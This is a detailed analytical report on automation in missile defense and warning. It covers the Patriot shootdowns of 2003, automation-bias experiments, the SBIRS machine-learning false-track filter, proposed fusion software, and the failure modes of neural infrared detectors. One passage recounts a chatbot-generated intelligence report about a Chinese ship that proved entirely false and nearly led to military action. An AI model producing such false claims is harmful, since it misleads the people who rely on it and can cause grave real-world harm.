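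The battery lacked two other checks. It could send encrypted IFF challenges, but it did not have the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board listed this as a contributory factor, although a power failure affecting the whole transponder would have disabled both modes. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had seen that picture.

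The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing procedures.

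According to the defense analyst Paul Scharre, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, quotes Scharre on this point.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

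On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, which guided the last part of its flight, found no missile and homed in on White's aircraft instead.

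The standby step failed as a human check because, in automatic mode, an order to get ready was also an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

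Accounts of the original error differ. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary says that two Patriot batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but it does not explain the misidentification. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that a coordination center made the same mistake. Hawley, by contrast, describes a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference.

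Both descriptions may be right. Ding explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The echoes would then have come from a real aircraft, and the processing would have turned them into a false missile track.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Radar A is tracking an aircraft 30 kilometers away at an altitude of 6 kilometers. A pulse from radar B, a similar set nearby, also bounces off the aircraft and reaches A. If A cannot distinguish this pulse from its own, it measures the delay from its own last transmission, much as the radar at Thule probably did with echoes from the Moon. If the pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after A's own echo, it appears to come from an object 15 kilometers farther along the same line of sight. Radar A therefore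 reports a false second object at a range of 45 kilometers and an altitude of 9 kilometers.

The ghost can also appear to move like a missile. If the timing of the two radars drifts by 8 microseconds every second, then

apparent speed = c × drift ÷ 2 = 300,000 km/s × 0.000008 ÷ 2 = 1.2 km/s

The ghost drifts at about the speed of a ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometers, more than four times the speed of a cruising jet. Because the drift is smooth, requiring several detections in a row would not remove the ghost. Agreement between two batteries would also be weak confirmation, because interference between neighboring radars can affect both.

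Hawley does not say how many seconds were available in this case, but a missile with a range of 150 kilometers is in flight for about three minutes, and some of that time passes before the radar detects it.

### How rare errors became a large share of the shots

Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot engaged 11 targets.

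Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The error rate per observation was far lower, because the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet two of the 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. This share was high despite the low error rate because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

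The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in 2003. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in many exercises, and to improve the data links between air-defense systems.

Ding doubts that better operators alone would have prevented much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the classification. He puts more blame on a development process in which soldiers first tried the system when it was nearly finished and costly to change. Hawley agrees about the process but also wants crews with enough experience to know when the system is likely to be wrong. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed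 by one minute of panic", and even experienced crews would have trouble staying alert through it.

After 2003, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kind of error still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Machine learning would make at least one part of an investigation harder. The British board could examine the criteria that the Tornado had met and judge them too broad. A neural network's criteria are implicit in a large number of numerical weights, so investigators would have to run many simulated flights through the network to find out which aircraft it misclassifies as missiles.

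### Automation bias

The Patriot crews are a common example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong report despite evidence against it. A crew that accepts a false warning could be making an error of commission. Falcone and colleagues argue that the bias is especially common in military settings because of training and trust in the organization.

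The Tornado case fits this definition only partly. The crew trusted the system, as they had been trained to, but they had little evidence against it. The symbol, the track and the lack of an IFF reply all indicated a missile. An experiment can separate the effect of trust from that of lacking evidence by giving people reliable evidence that the machine is wrong and recording whether they use it.

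*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task that included monitoring gauges. Some also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

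Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defense. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least AI experience were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to a new tool might therefore increase operators' trust in it more than their ability to catch its mistakes.

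Neither experiment used professional warning crews, and none of the participants faced any danger, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how often a missile-warning crew would accept a false report. But professionals do make related mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet that had been falsely identified as an anti-ship missile. After the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

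The false chatbot-based report about a Chinese ship, which CNN revealed in September 2026, is evidence about how people accept machine output, not about sensors. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Truthout, also relaying CNN's account, reports that military aircraft had already deployed when officials found the claim to be "entirely false". In the end, the military did not board the ship. An unnamed source described the report as entirely false and said it "almost started a war". It is unclear what checks the analyst and others made, so automation bias is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

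### Whether operators should see the raw data

Falcone and colleagues argue that the further operators are from the original data, the more likely they are to overestimate a system's accuracy. An operator who interprets radar data decides whether a missile is there, but if an algorithm interprets the data, the operator may see only its conclusion about whether an attack is in progress.

An operator who has no information beyond the alarm can add little. In the imagined system described earlier, about 1 percent of alarms are real. If every alarm looks the same, approving all of them, or a random selection, leaves about 99 percent of the approved alarms false, and rejecting them all misses every launch. To improve on the machine, the operator needs evidence that differs between real and false alarms. The officers who canceled the alert of November 1979 had such evidence from satellites and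 radars.

The main objection is that people cannot read all the raw data in the time available. The hypothetical infrared sensor described earlier would produce 120 million pixel readings in two minutes. Hawley similarly argues that Patriot's ballistic-missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step. Operators who intervened too much during an attack by many missiles at once could be overwhelmed.

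Even correct data may not help a crew under pressure. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. Ding found that an engineer had pushed years earlier for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without that indicator, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments themselves during combat.

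As a practical compromise, a display could show operators a small amount of evidence chosen for the decision. For an infrared warning, this could be the few image patches used to form the track, the change in brightness over time and the reasons for the classification. This would help a crew recognize some kinds of clutter and artifacts, but the crew would depend on software to select the right evidence.

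In the Patriot cases, more data from the same radar might have helped little. The crew that shot down the Tornado mainly needed to know where friendly aircraft were flying. In the F/A-18 case, the raw echoes might have shown signs of interference, but the crew would have had to recognize them within a minute or two. Infrared satellite data would have been easier to interpret, because a false missile track would have had no matching plume.

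## The machine-learning filter for false tracks from US warning satellites

Northrop Grumman has developed software for the SBIRS warning satellites that learns its criteria from past tracks, whereas engineers wrote the criteria that led Patriot to misclassify the Tornado. The company and the Space Force call the software False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It is the best-documented case of machine learning in US missile warning, although the public record consists of one Space Force article, an interview and a few news reports. None of them describes the model in detail or gives the result of an independent test.

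### How the filter sorts tracks

Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that a Space Force team proposed the filter and won $3 million for it in an internal competition. Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the warning satellites, led the team. The total budget was $5.4 million. The team expected new satellites and foreign conflicts to give crews ever more tracks to check.

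The filter runs on the ground and leaves the existing detection software unchanged. After that software forms a track, the filter analyzes dozens of the track's features, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the event as real or false. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defense-technology news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the filter was trained on real-world data and uses "profiles" of speed, shape and altitude. For an object only a few pixels wide, "shape" probably refers to its path or to the rise and fall in its brightness.

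Northrop Grumman has not disclosed what type of model the filter uses. A standard classifier for this task would be trained on logged tracks that analysts had labeled real or false, until missile tracks tended to score high and other tracks low. Developers would then choose a score below which the software demotes a track. Any mistakes in the labels would carry over into the model. For example, if crews had logged a faint launch as false, the model would learn to dismiss similar launches.

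Falcone and colleagues expected developers to rely on simulated data because launches are rare. Launches of short-range missiles are no longer rare. SBIRS detected nearly 1,000 launches in 2019, according to Air Force Times' *Liftoff to orbit in under an hour*. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reports that the US military had tracked more than 11,000 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. But nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack, so real data on intercontinental missiles can come only from tests and exercises. The filter's training data may therefore include thousands of examples from regional wars and very few of the kind of launch that matters most for nuclear warning.

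### What is in service

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by the end of March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected operational use that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that the filter was accepted or put into use, and Agahi, writing in 2026, mentions only the 2024 development work.

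The filter's status is unknown, and this silence is only weak evidence that it failed or was cancelled. McCorvey said the competition had let her team avoid the military's normal budget process, so the project may have left few public records. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has no entry for the filter, but that office mostly oversees programs far larger than $5.4 million.

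The Space Force accepted a different SBIRS upgrade on April 25, 2025, weeks after the filter was due. According to Space Systems Command, its purchasing arm, that project replaced old equipment with modern mobile ground stations.

The better evidence that machine-learning software is already in use comes from FORGE, a new ground system for SBIRS and its successors. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software on September 23, 2025. Its developer, SciTec (2025), claims that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" (in every layer) and greatly increases the system's sensitivity. If this is accurate, machine learning has been part of operational US missile warning since that date.

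The claim needs some caution because SciTec was promoting its own product, and its wording leaves unclear whether a learned model detects plumes or does something minor. In their official accounts of the delivery, Space Systems Command and Space Operations Command, whose crews use the software, mention neither AI nor the false-track filter. Other companies are even vaguer. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI that merges sensor data for missile-defense crews but names no warning product in service.

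More sensitive processing could also increase the need for a filter. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and the same should apply to software that detects fainter signals in the same data. Whether FORGE includes Northrop Grumman's filter is not public.

### What the published figures mean

Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, Sodders writes, and there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are tracks that crews have to dismiss, not false warnings to commanders, which are far rarer. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event. These figures come from the filter's sponsors, and the trade press repeated them.

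If the 80 percent cut applies to that ratio, 240 false tracks remain for every real one. The share of tracks that are real rises from about 0.08 percent to about 0.4 percent, so more than 99 in 100 are still false. For a track to have an even chance of being real, the filter would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false tracks.

The ratio is doubtful, however. If only one in 1,201 of the 6,500 monthly events were real, there would be about 65 real events a year, far fewer than the launches SBIRS detected in 2019. The figure of 11,000 launches is even harder to reconcile with the ratio. General James Dickinson, who gave that figure, left US Space Command in January 2024, so the count covers less than two years and averages more than 450 launches a month.

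Perhaps the Space Force counts only certain launches as "real events", or perhaps it counts false alarms at an earlier stage of processing than the 6,500 events. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

| Assumption | False tracks per real one | Share real before the filter | Share real after an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published ratio | 1,200 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 6,500 events a month, 1,000 launches a year | 77 | 1.3% | 6% |
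| 6,500 events a month, 450 launches a month | 13 | 7% | 27% |

Most tracks are false in every row, even after the cut.

The filter would still save crews considerable work. At 6,500 events a month, one arrives about every seven minutes. If nearly all are false and the filter removes 80 percent of the false ones, a crew would have about half an hour between events.

An 80 percent cut in false tracks does not necessarily mean an 80 percent cut in false warnings. The easiest tracks to remove are those that look least like missiles, and crews would probably have dismissed most of them anyway. A false track that could convince a crew is likely to resemble a missile in speed, path and brightness, so the filter would also score it highly. To measure the effect on false warnings, the Space Force would have to compare how many false tracks crews accepted with and without the filter.

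The claim that the filter discarded no real events also depends on how many real events the study included, which the Space Force has not published. If a filter wrongly discards a share p of real tracks, then

chance of discarding none of n real tracks = (1 − p)^n

At 1,200 false tracks to each real one, 100,000 tracks would include about 83 real ones. A filter that wrongly discarded 3.5 percent of launches, or about 35 in a year with 1,000 launches, would still have a 5 percent chance of keeping all 83. At 77 false tracks to each real one, the study would have included nearly 1,300 real tracks, and the same calculation would give two or three discarded launches a year.

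Even these limits assume that the developers tested the filter on tracks they had not used to tune it. If they set the cutoff just below the lowest-scoring real track in the study, even a poor filter would have kept every real track.

### Whether operators still see the rejected tracks

The sources disagree about whether the software is meant to reduce the number of false events operators see. Sodders says the aim is fewer false events "presented to operators". According to Stengel, the software marks a track as unlikely to be a missile but still presents it to an operator, who decides.

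If Stengel is right, the filter doesn't reduce the number of tracks on the screen, but operators save time because they check the marked ones faster. Suppose an operator normally spends 30 seconds on each track. Checking 1,200 false tracks would take ten hours. If the filter marks 960 of them and the operator spends five seconds on each of those, the total falls to three hours and 20 minutes.

Operators might stop spending those five seconds after months in which every marked track proved false, because they would have little reason to look closely at the next one. The students in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues made a similar error when they relied on their aid to point out events. A crew that stopped examining marked tracks would in effect be deleting them, even though the official procedure still included a human decision.

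SBIRS satellites send unprocessed infrared data to the ground along with the events they detect on board, according to the U.S. Space Force. Analysts who are not on warning duty could therefore check a random sample of rejected tracks against the unprocessed data each week. A few confirmed launches in the sample would show that the filter's cutoff was too strict.

### Why a filter cannot create a missile

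A filter that only removes or demotes tracks can't add false ones. It can still make a dangerous error by suppressing the track of a real missile, especially a new type whose speed or path differs from those in the filter's training data.

A learned detector works on the image or the radar signal itself and can report a missile where no earlier software had found anything. It can also miss a real one. Software that fuses data from several sensors can make both errors too, because it can raise the confidence of a weak false detection or lower that of a real one. What a learned model can get wrong therefore depends on how engineers connect it to the rest of the system:

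| Arrangement | Can it add a false missile? | Can it suppress a real one? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that deletes tracks | No | Yes |
| Filter that marks tracks for an operator | No | Only if the operator ignores marked tracks |
| Learned detector that replaces the old one | Yes | Yes |
| Learned detector beside the old one, either can raise an alarm | Yes | No |
| Learned detector beside the old one, both must agree | No | Yes |
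| Learned fusion that makes the final assessment | Yes | Yes |

The same network appears in three rows, each with different risks. When both detectors must agree, the learned detector filters the conventional one's output.

A filter can still contribute to a false warning indirectly. Operators may trust a track more because it passed the filter, even if 240 of every 241 tracks that pass are false. If the display also labels these tracks "real", it gives operators further unwarranted confidence in the false ones.

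Engineers might also use the filter as a reason to make the detector more sensitive. A fivefold increase in incoming false tracks would cancel out an 80 percent cut. For the hypothetical infrared sensor described earlier, lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to about 4.7 would increase detections from noise almost fivefold. False tracks from noise would increase even faster, because each track requires several detections. That might be worthwhile if the system caught fainter missiles, but crews would no longer get the promised reduction in false tracks.

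### Would fewer false tracks lower nuclear risk?

Supporters of learned software argue that it could make nuclear war by mistake less likely. Each false track gives a crew another chance to make a wrong decision, and removing it leaves more time for the remaining tracks. Keeping the old software is also risky because more satellites and more sensitive sensors will produce more tracks for the same crews. Agahi writes that the filter could help operators concentrate on credible threats, and that AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. US intelligence already has the material for such comparisons. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* quotes a description of the National Air and Space Intelligence Center's catalog of infrared signatures of aircraft and missiles.

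Critics reply that the model will be least reliable when a mistake would be most serious, during a nuclear attack or when a country first uses a new missile. Stengel acknowledges that developers will have to add new weapons to the model as they appear. Agahi also warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat, and that people may rely too heavily on its assessments.

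The known false warnings offer limited support for the argument about workload. None of the alarms at Thule, Serpukhov-15 and NORAD happened because a crew had too many tracks to check. But those crews worked with far fewer sensors, and overload may be a greater danger now.

The filter is easiest to justify when it reduces routine work and leaves unusual tracks to people. It could do this by demoting only tracks that closely resemble known false ones and passing the rest to an operator. The operator would then see a new missile's track even if it didn't look like an old missile's. The 80 percent figure would fall, because some unfamiliar false tracks would also get through.

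*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, an openly published research project on infrared satellite data, divides the work similarly. It combines a classifier and a false-data filter with a tool that compares new tracks with historical ones. Its premise is that algorithms are needed to process large amounts of data, while trained operators are better at recognizing unique situations. The comparison tool would also give operators something the Patriot crews largely lacked, which is some evidence for disagreeing with the classifier.

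### The fusion software the Pentagon wants

The fusion software that the Pentagon was seeking in September 2026 would have a much wider role than the filter. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for proposals, due September 24, that does not mention nuclear warning. Military Times discusses it in the context of missile defense, where crews must decide quickly when to use scarce interceptors.

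The software would fuse sensor data with classified intelligence reports, score its alerts, and attribute events to specific actors or weapons. The five-second limit, which the unit would prefer to cut to two, covers the time between the arrival of data and their display, not the time a person has to decide. But the unit also wants direct connections to automated command-and-control systems, and it allows for alerts that support automated workflows instead of going to an analyst for review. Other software might then act on a false alert without an operator having the chance to reject it.

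Unlike Northrop Grumman's filter, such software could create a false threat, and using intelligence reports gives it a way to do so that sensor-only software lacks. Suppose a weak infrared signal has a one-in-1,200 chance of being a launch. An intelligence report predicts a launch from the same place, so the software multiplies the odds by 100, raising the chance to about 8 percent. If an operator has read the same report and does not know that the score already includes it, the operator may multiply the odds by 100 again and put the chance at 89 percent. If the report is false, like the one about the Chinese ship, the original one-in-1,200 chance was the better estimate.

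The unit requires transparent reasoning and information about where the data came from, which could help an operator notice that a report has been counted twice. Vendors must also give the government documentation of their models and of the training and test data.

The solicitation sets numerical limits for delay and data volume, including bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute, but none for false alerts or missed launches. Vendors can stand out by offering the ability to validate a model against representative operational test cases, but the solicitation does not require it. They must demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment, where they could not use the classified reports and sensor data it is supposed to combine.

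## Neural networks that search infrared and radar data for small targets

Unlike Northrop Grumman's filter, a neural network that searches the image directly can add a false missile detection. It marks spots a few pixels wide, and it can mark one where there is no target, even when the sensor recorded the scene correctly.

*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 1,000 papers on this task and lists SBIRS and early-warning systems among the task's uses. About 64 percent of the methods it reviews use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. At least 70 percent of the publications come from laboratories in China, and the most active researcher works at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university.

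No government appears to have published a test of such a network in a fielded nuclear warning system. Most published results come from small collections of images showing aircraft, ships and other everyday targets. These results are good evidence of the kinds of errors the networks make, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often one would make errors on a warning satellite.

### From an image to a detection

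Most of these networks process one image at a time. The software first resizes the image to standard dimensions and converts its brightness values to a standard range.

The network then computes features, which are numbers that describe the area around each pixel, using small grids of weights called filters. For example, a three-by-three filter might have a weight of 8 in the center and −1 in the eight surrounding positions. The software multiplies each pixel by the weight in its position and adds the results. The sum is zero on a uniform patch, whatever its brightness. If the central pixel is 10 units brighter than its neighbors, the sum is 80.

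An engineer could write a single filter by hand, but a network contains thousands of them in successive layers, and training sets their weights. The training software compares the network's output on labeled images with the correct answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so the same spot can produce different features over open sea and at the edge of a cloud.

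The network uses these features to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The software marks pixels that score above a threshold, commonly 0.5, and groups adjoining marked pixels into one detection.

According to *Seeing Through the Noise* (2025), many network designs raise the number of false alarms by emphasizing fine detail, where a distant target and a noise spike can look alike. The broad background pattern makes it harder to locate a target precisely, but it also contains information that helps the network reject false alarms.

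### What the usual scores measure

Researchers usually report two scores, which Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, define as follows:

detection probability = real targets matched by a detection ÷ all real targets

false-alarm rate = pixels in detections that match no target ÷ all pixels examined

Under the usual rule, a detection matches a target if their centers are less than three pixels apart. Papers generally give the false-alarm rate in pixels per million.

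A rate of ten false pixels per million produces 10 false pixels in every image from a one-million-pixel sensor. If the sensor records one image a second, that amounts to 36,000 false pixels an hour before tracking. In the earlier example, Gaussian noise at a threshold of five standard deviations produced about 1,030 false detections an hour on the same sensor.

The score counts pixels, so 36,000 false pixels could be 36,000 single specks or 4,000 detections of nine pixels each. It also leaves out timing, which strongly affects how often a tracker forms false tracks. If the false pixels are scattered at random, a tracker that requires three detections in a row within a 25-pixel gate forms a false track about every 18 days. If the same ten spots produce false detections in every image, the score is identical, but the tracker can form ten false tracks within three seconds. A test on unrelated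 single images cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Scaling an empty image

Many image-processing programs scale each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels:

new value = 255 × (old value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Thermal cameras commonly adjust their gain automatically. As *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) explains, an object that gives off constant heat can therefore change brightness from one image to the next.

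Scaling each image so that its values run from 0 to 255 can make noise look like a target. Suppose the background in an image has values from 100 to 106 and a real target has a value of 160. Scaling multiplies each value's difference from the minimum by 4.25, so the target becomes 255 and the highest noise peak becomes about 26. If the next image has the same background noise but no target, scaling multiplies the differences by 42.5, and the noise peak becomes 255, as bright as the real target was.

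The rest of the empty image also becomes speckled, and a network could learn to treat that as a warning sign, but only if it trained on empty images scaled in the same way. It would have no such examples if every training image contained a bright target.

Engineers could use one fixed scale for all images instead, although that can hide faint targets. If a sensor distinguishes 16,384 levels of brightness and the software reduces them to 256, each new level covers 64 old ones. The target in the example, 54 units above the highest noise peak, could fall on the same level as the noise. A better solution is to keep the sensor's original precision and express each pixel's brightness as a multiple of the measured noise. The method used by warning satellites is not public.

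Compressing radar data can also cause false detections. *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026) compares compressing raw radar echoes with compressing the image that software makes from them. At four bits per sample, compressing the image preserved 86 percent of the original detections, compared with 75 percent for compressing the echoes. But it also spread distortion across the image, and the detector reported this distortion as targets. The detector was conventional, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

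### Backgrounds missing from the training data

Researchers usually train and test a network on different images from the same dataset. Pang and colleagues retrained 14 networks and also tested them on datasets they had not been trained on. The study used three public datasets: SIRST (427 images), NUDT-SIRST (1,327 images) and IRSTD-1k (1,000 images).

The 14 networks trained on the infrared dataset NUDT-SIRST each produced between 2.6 and 23 times as many false pixels on a second infrared dataset, IRSTD-1k. SCTransNet had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 14 on NUDT-SIRST but the largest increase on IRSTD-1k. Its detection probability also fell, from more than 99 percent to about 90 percent.

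Some of the increase occurred because IRSTD-1k, which includes woods and buildings, is harder. SCTransNet produced 16.8 false pixels per million on it even after training on other images from that dataset. Training on NUDT-SIRST instead raised the rate about fivefold, to 89.5.

In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this kind of error. They trained networks on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third. They attribute much of the difference between datasets to phase, the part of an image's frequency pattern that determines where edges and spots fall, so they simulated phase variations during training. With this and two smaller changes, a network called MSHNet produced 62 percent fewer false pixels on IRSTD-1k, and its detection probability rose from 87 to 90 percent.

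| Network | Trained on | Tested on | False pixels per million | False pixels an hour on the imagined sensor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCTransNet | NUDT-SIRST | NUDT-SIRST | 3.9 | 14,000 | Pang and colleagues |
| SCTransNet | NUDT-SIRST | SIRST | 11.6 | 42,000 | Pang and colleagues |
| SCTransNet | NUDT-SIRST | IRSTD-1k | 89.5 | 322,000 | Pang and colleagues |
| SCTransNet | IRSTD-1k | IRSTD-1k | 16.8 | 61,000 | Pang and colleagues |
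| MSHNet | SIRST and NUDT-SIRST | IRSTD-1k | 111.7 | 402,000 | Fu and colleagues |
| MSHNet with the changes | SIRST and NUDT-SIRST | IRSTD-1k | 41.9 | 151,000 | Fu and colleagues |

The hourly figures only illustrate scale, because a warning satellite's images would contain different backgrounds and its engineers would probably set a threshold much higher than 0.5.

Training on more varied data can reduce false detections more than training on data that closely matches the test images. The network MRF3Net produced 13.5 false pixels per million on the SIRST dataset after training on SIRST itself, but only 4.6 after training on IRSTD-1k. Pang and colleagues suggest that IRSTD-1k contains the same kind of sky scenes as SIRST, as well as more difficult ground scenes.

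Conventional methods are not trained, so they avoid the problem of scenes that differ from the training data. Yet none of the six that Fu and colleagues tested on IRSTD-1k matched the improved MSHNet on either score. Of the six, the method with the fewest false pixels produced 54 per million and found only 65 percent of the targets. These results favor broader training and stricter testing over a return to hand-written filters, at least for scenes like those in the public datasets.

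The error breakdown by Pang and colleagues implies that, after SCTransNet was trained on IRSTD-1k, about 13 percent of its detections on that dataset and about 22 percent on NUDT-SIRST matched no target. Most images in these datasets contain a target. Targets are far rarer in a warning satellite's images, so nearly all detections there would be false.

### Simulated launches

The closest public work to missile warning is *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*, by Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023). Real images from warning satellites are not public, so they used ASSET, a simulator from the Air Force Institute of Technology. Their main dataset had 161,000 images of the view from geostationary orbit, each 128 pixels square. A target's peak signal averaged about ten times the variation in the surrounding background. The networks consistently found more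 than 80 percent of the targets with few false alarms.

The training and test images came from the same simulator, so this result does not show how the networks would perform on real data. Every image also contained exactly one target. The networks could learn about clutter from the thousands of background pixels in each image, but no image showed an empty scene, which is what a warning satellite records almost all the time.

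In the Air Force thesis *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks*, Sinn (2019) explains that training requires a vast amount of labeled data to cover different objects, backgrounds, weather and sensors. The ASSET simulator can supply this data, with the exact position of every target. It had 182 adjustable settings when Sinn used it, and each is an assumption that could be wrong.

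An easier method is to paste artificial targets onto recorded backgrounds. *MWIRSTD* (2024) says that many existing datasets do this and lack the complexity of real scenes. A telescope also blurs a distant point of light over several pixels. If the pasted targets lack that blur, the network may learn to recognize a missile as a single sharp pixel, which is also how a defective pixel looks. ASSET avoids this problem because it models the blur.

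Earlier work also relied on simulation. Resch's *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments* describes a neural network that distinguished a missile's warhead from debris by how their infrared signals changed over several seconds. It identified the warhead in 97 percent of 90 scenarios, but both the training and test signals were simulated. If the simulation misrepresented tumbling debris, the test data would have contained the same error as the training data and could not have revealed it.

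Tests with infrared images of ships have shown that networks trained only on synthetic images can work on real ones. Researchers can check this result for ships because they can photograph as many as they need, but they have no real data from a large nuclear attack to compare with the simulation.

### A forced choice and misplaced confidence

Some networks classify targets as well as detect them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes one such radar detector, with one class for clutter and one for each type of target. The network assigns each object to exactly one class, even if the object belongs to none of them.

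Such a network typically calculates a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent:

probability of a class = e^(raw score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose a network classifies objects as missiles, aircraft or clutter. It gives a real missile raw scores of 8, 5 and 4 for the three classes, which convert to a 94 percent probability of being a missile. An unfamiliar object, perhaps a burning gas well of a kind missing from the training data, matches no class well and gets scores of 1, −2 and −3. The network also assigns it a 94 percent probability of being a missile, because the formula that converts scores to probabilities uses only the differences between them. The network would classify the gas well as clutter only if it resembled the clutter in the training data.

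Even a strong match can be misleading. Imagine a network that relies mainly on one feature, f, related to brightness. In the training data, f is below 4 for clutter and between 6 and 9 for plumes. Training produces this formula:

probability of a missile = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10 − 2f))

The probability is 12 percent at f = 4 and 88 percent at f = 6. Sunlight reflected from a high cloud might give f = 20, far outside the training data. The formula then gives a probability of almost exactly 100 percent, higher than for any real plume in the training set. Real networks use many more features, but their confidence can also keep rising beyond the training data.

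### An error repeated by the tracker

Tracking removes most random noise, but a network's mistakes can recur in the same place because nearly identical images of the same cloud produce nearly identical scores. A tracker that counts each score as new evidence will overestimate the probability that the cloud is a target.

Suppose the chance that a hot spot is a launch starts at one in 100,000, the base rate in the earlier example. The network marks the spot as a missile in five successive images, and it is 20 times as likely to mark a missile this way as anything else. If the five detections are independent, they multiply the odds of a launch by 20 five times, or by 3.2 million, and the chance rises to 97 percent. If all five repeat a single misreading of a cloud, they count as one detection, and the chance is only 0.02 percent.

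The tracker can also make further false detections more likely. Some trackers accept weaker detections near the predicted position of an existing track, so that they don't lose a real target when it fades. If a false detection has started a track, a spot too weak to pass the normal threshold can then keep that track going.

Developers can look for this problem by measuring how often an error in one image recurs in the next, which requires continuous recordings rather than single-image datasets.

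### Ghost targets from reflected radar pulses

The false missile tracks near Patriot batteries probably involved pulses from a neighboring radar. A single radar can also produce a false detection through multipath reflection, in which its pulse bounces off another object on the way to the target or back. Most open research on multipath reflection concerns car radar, where metal guardrails often cause it.

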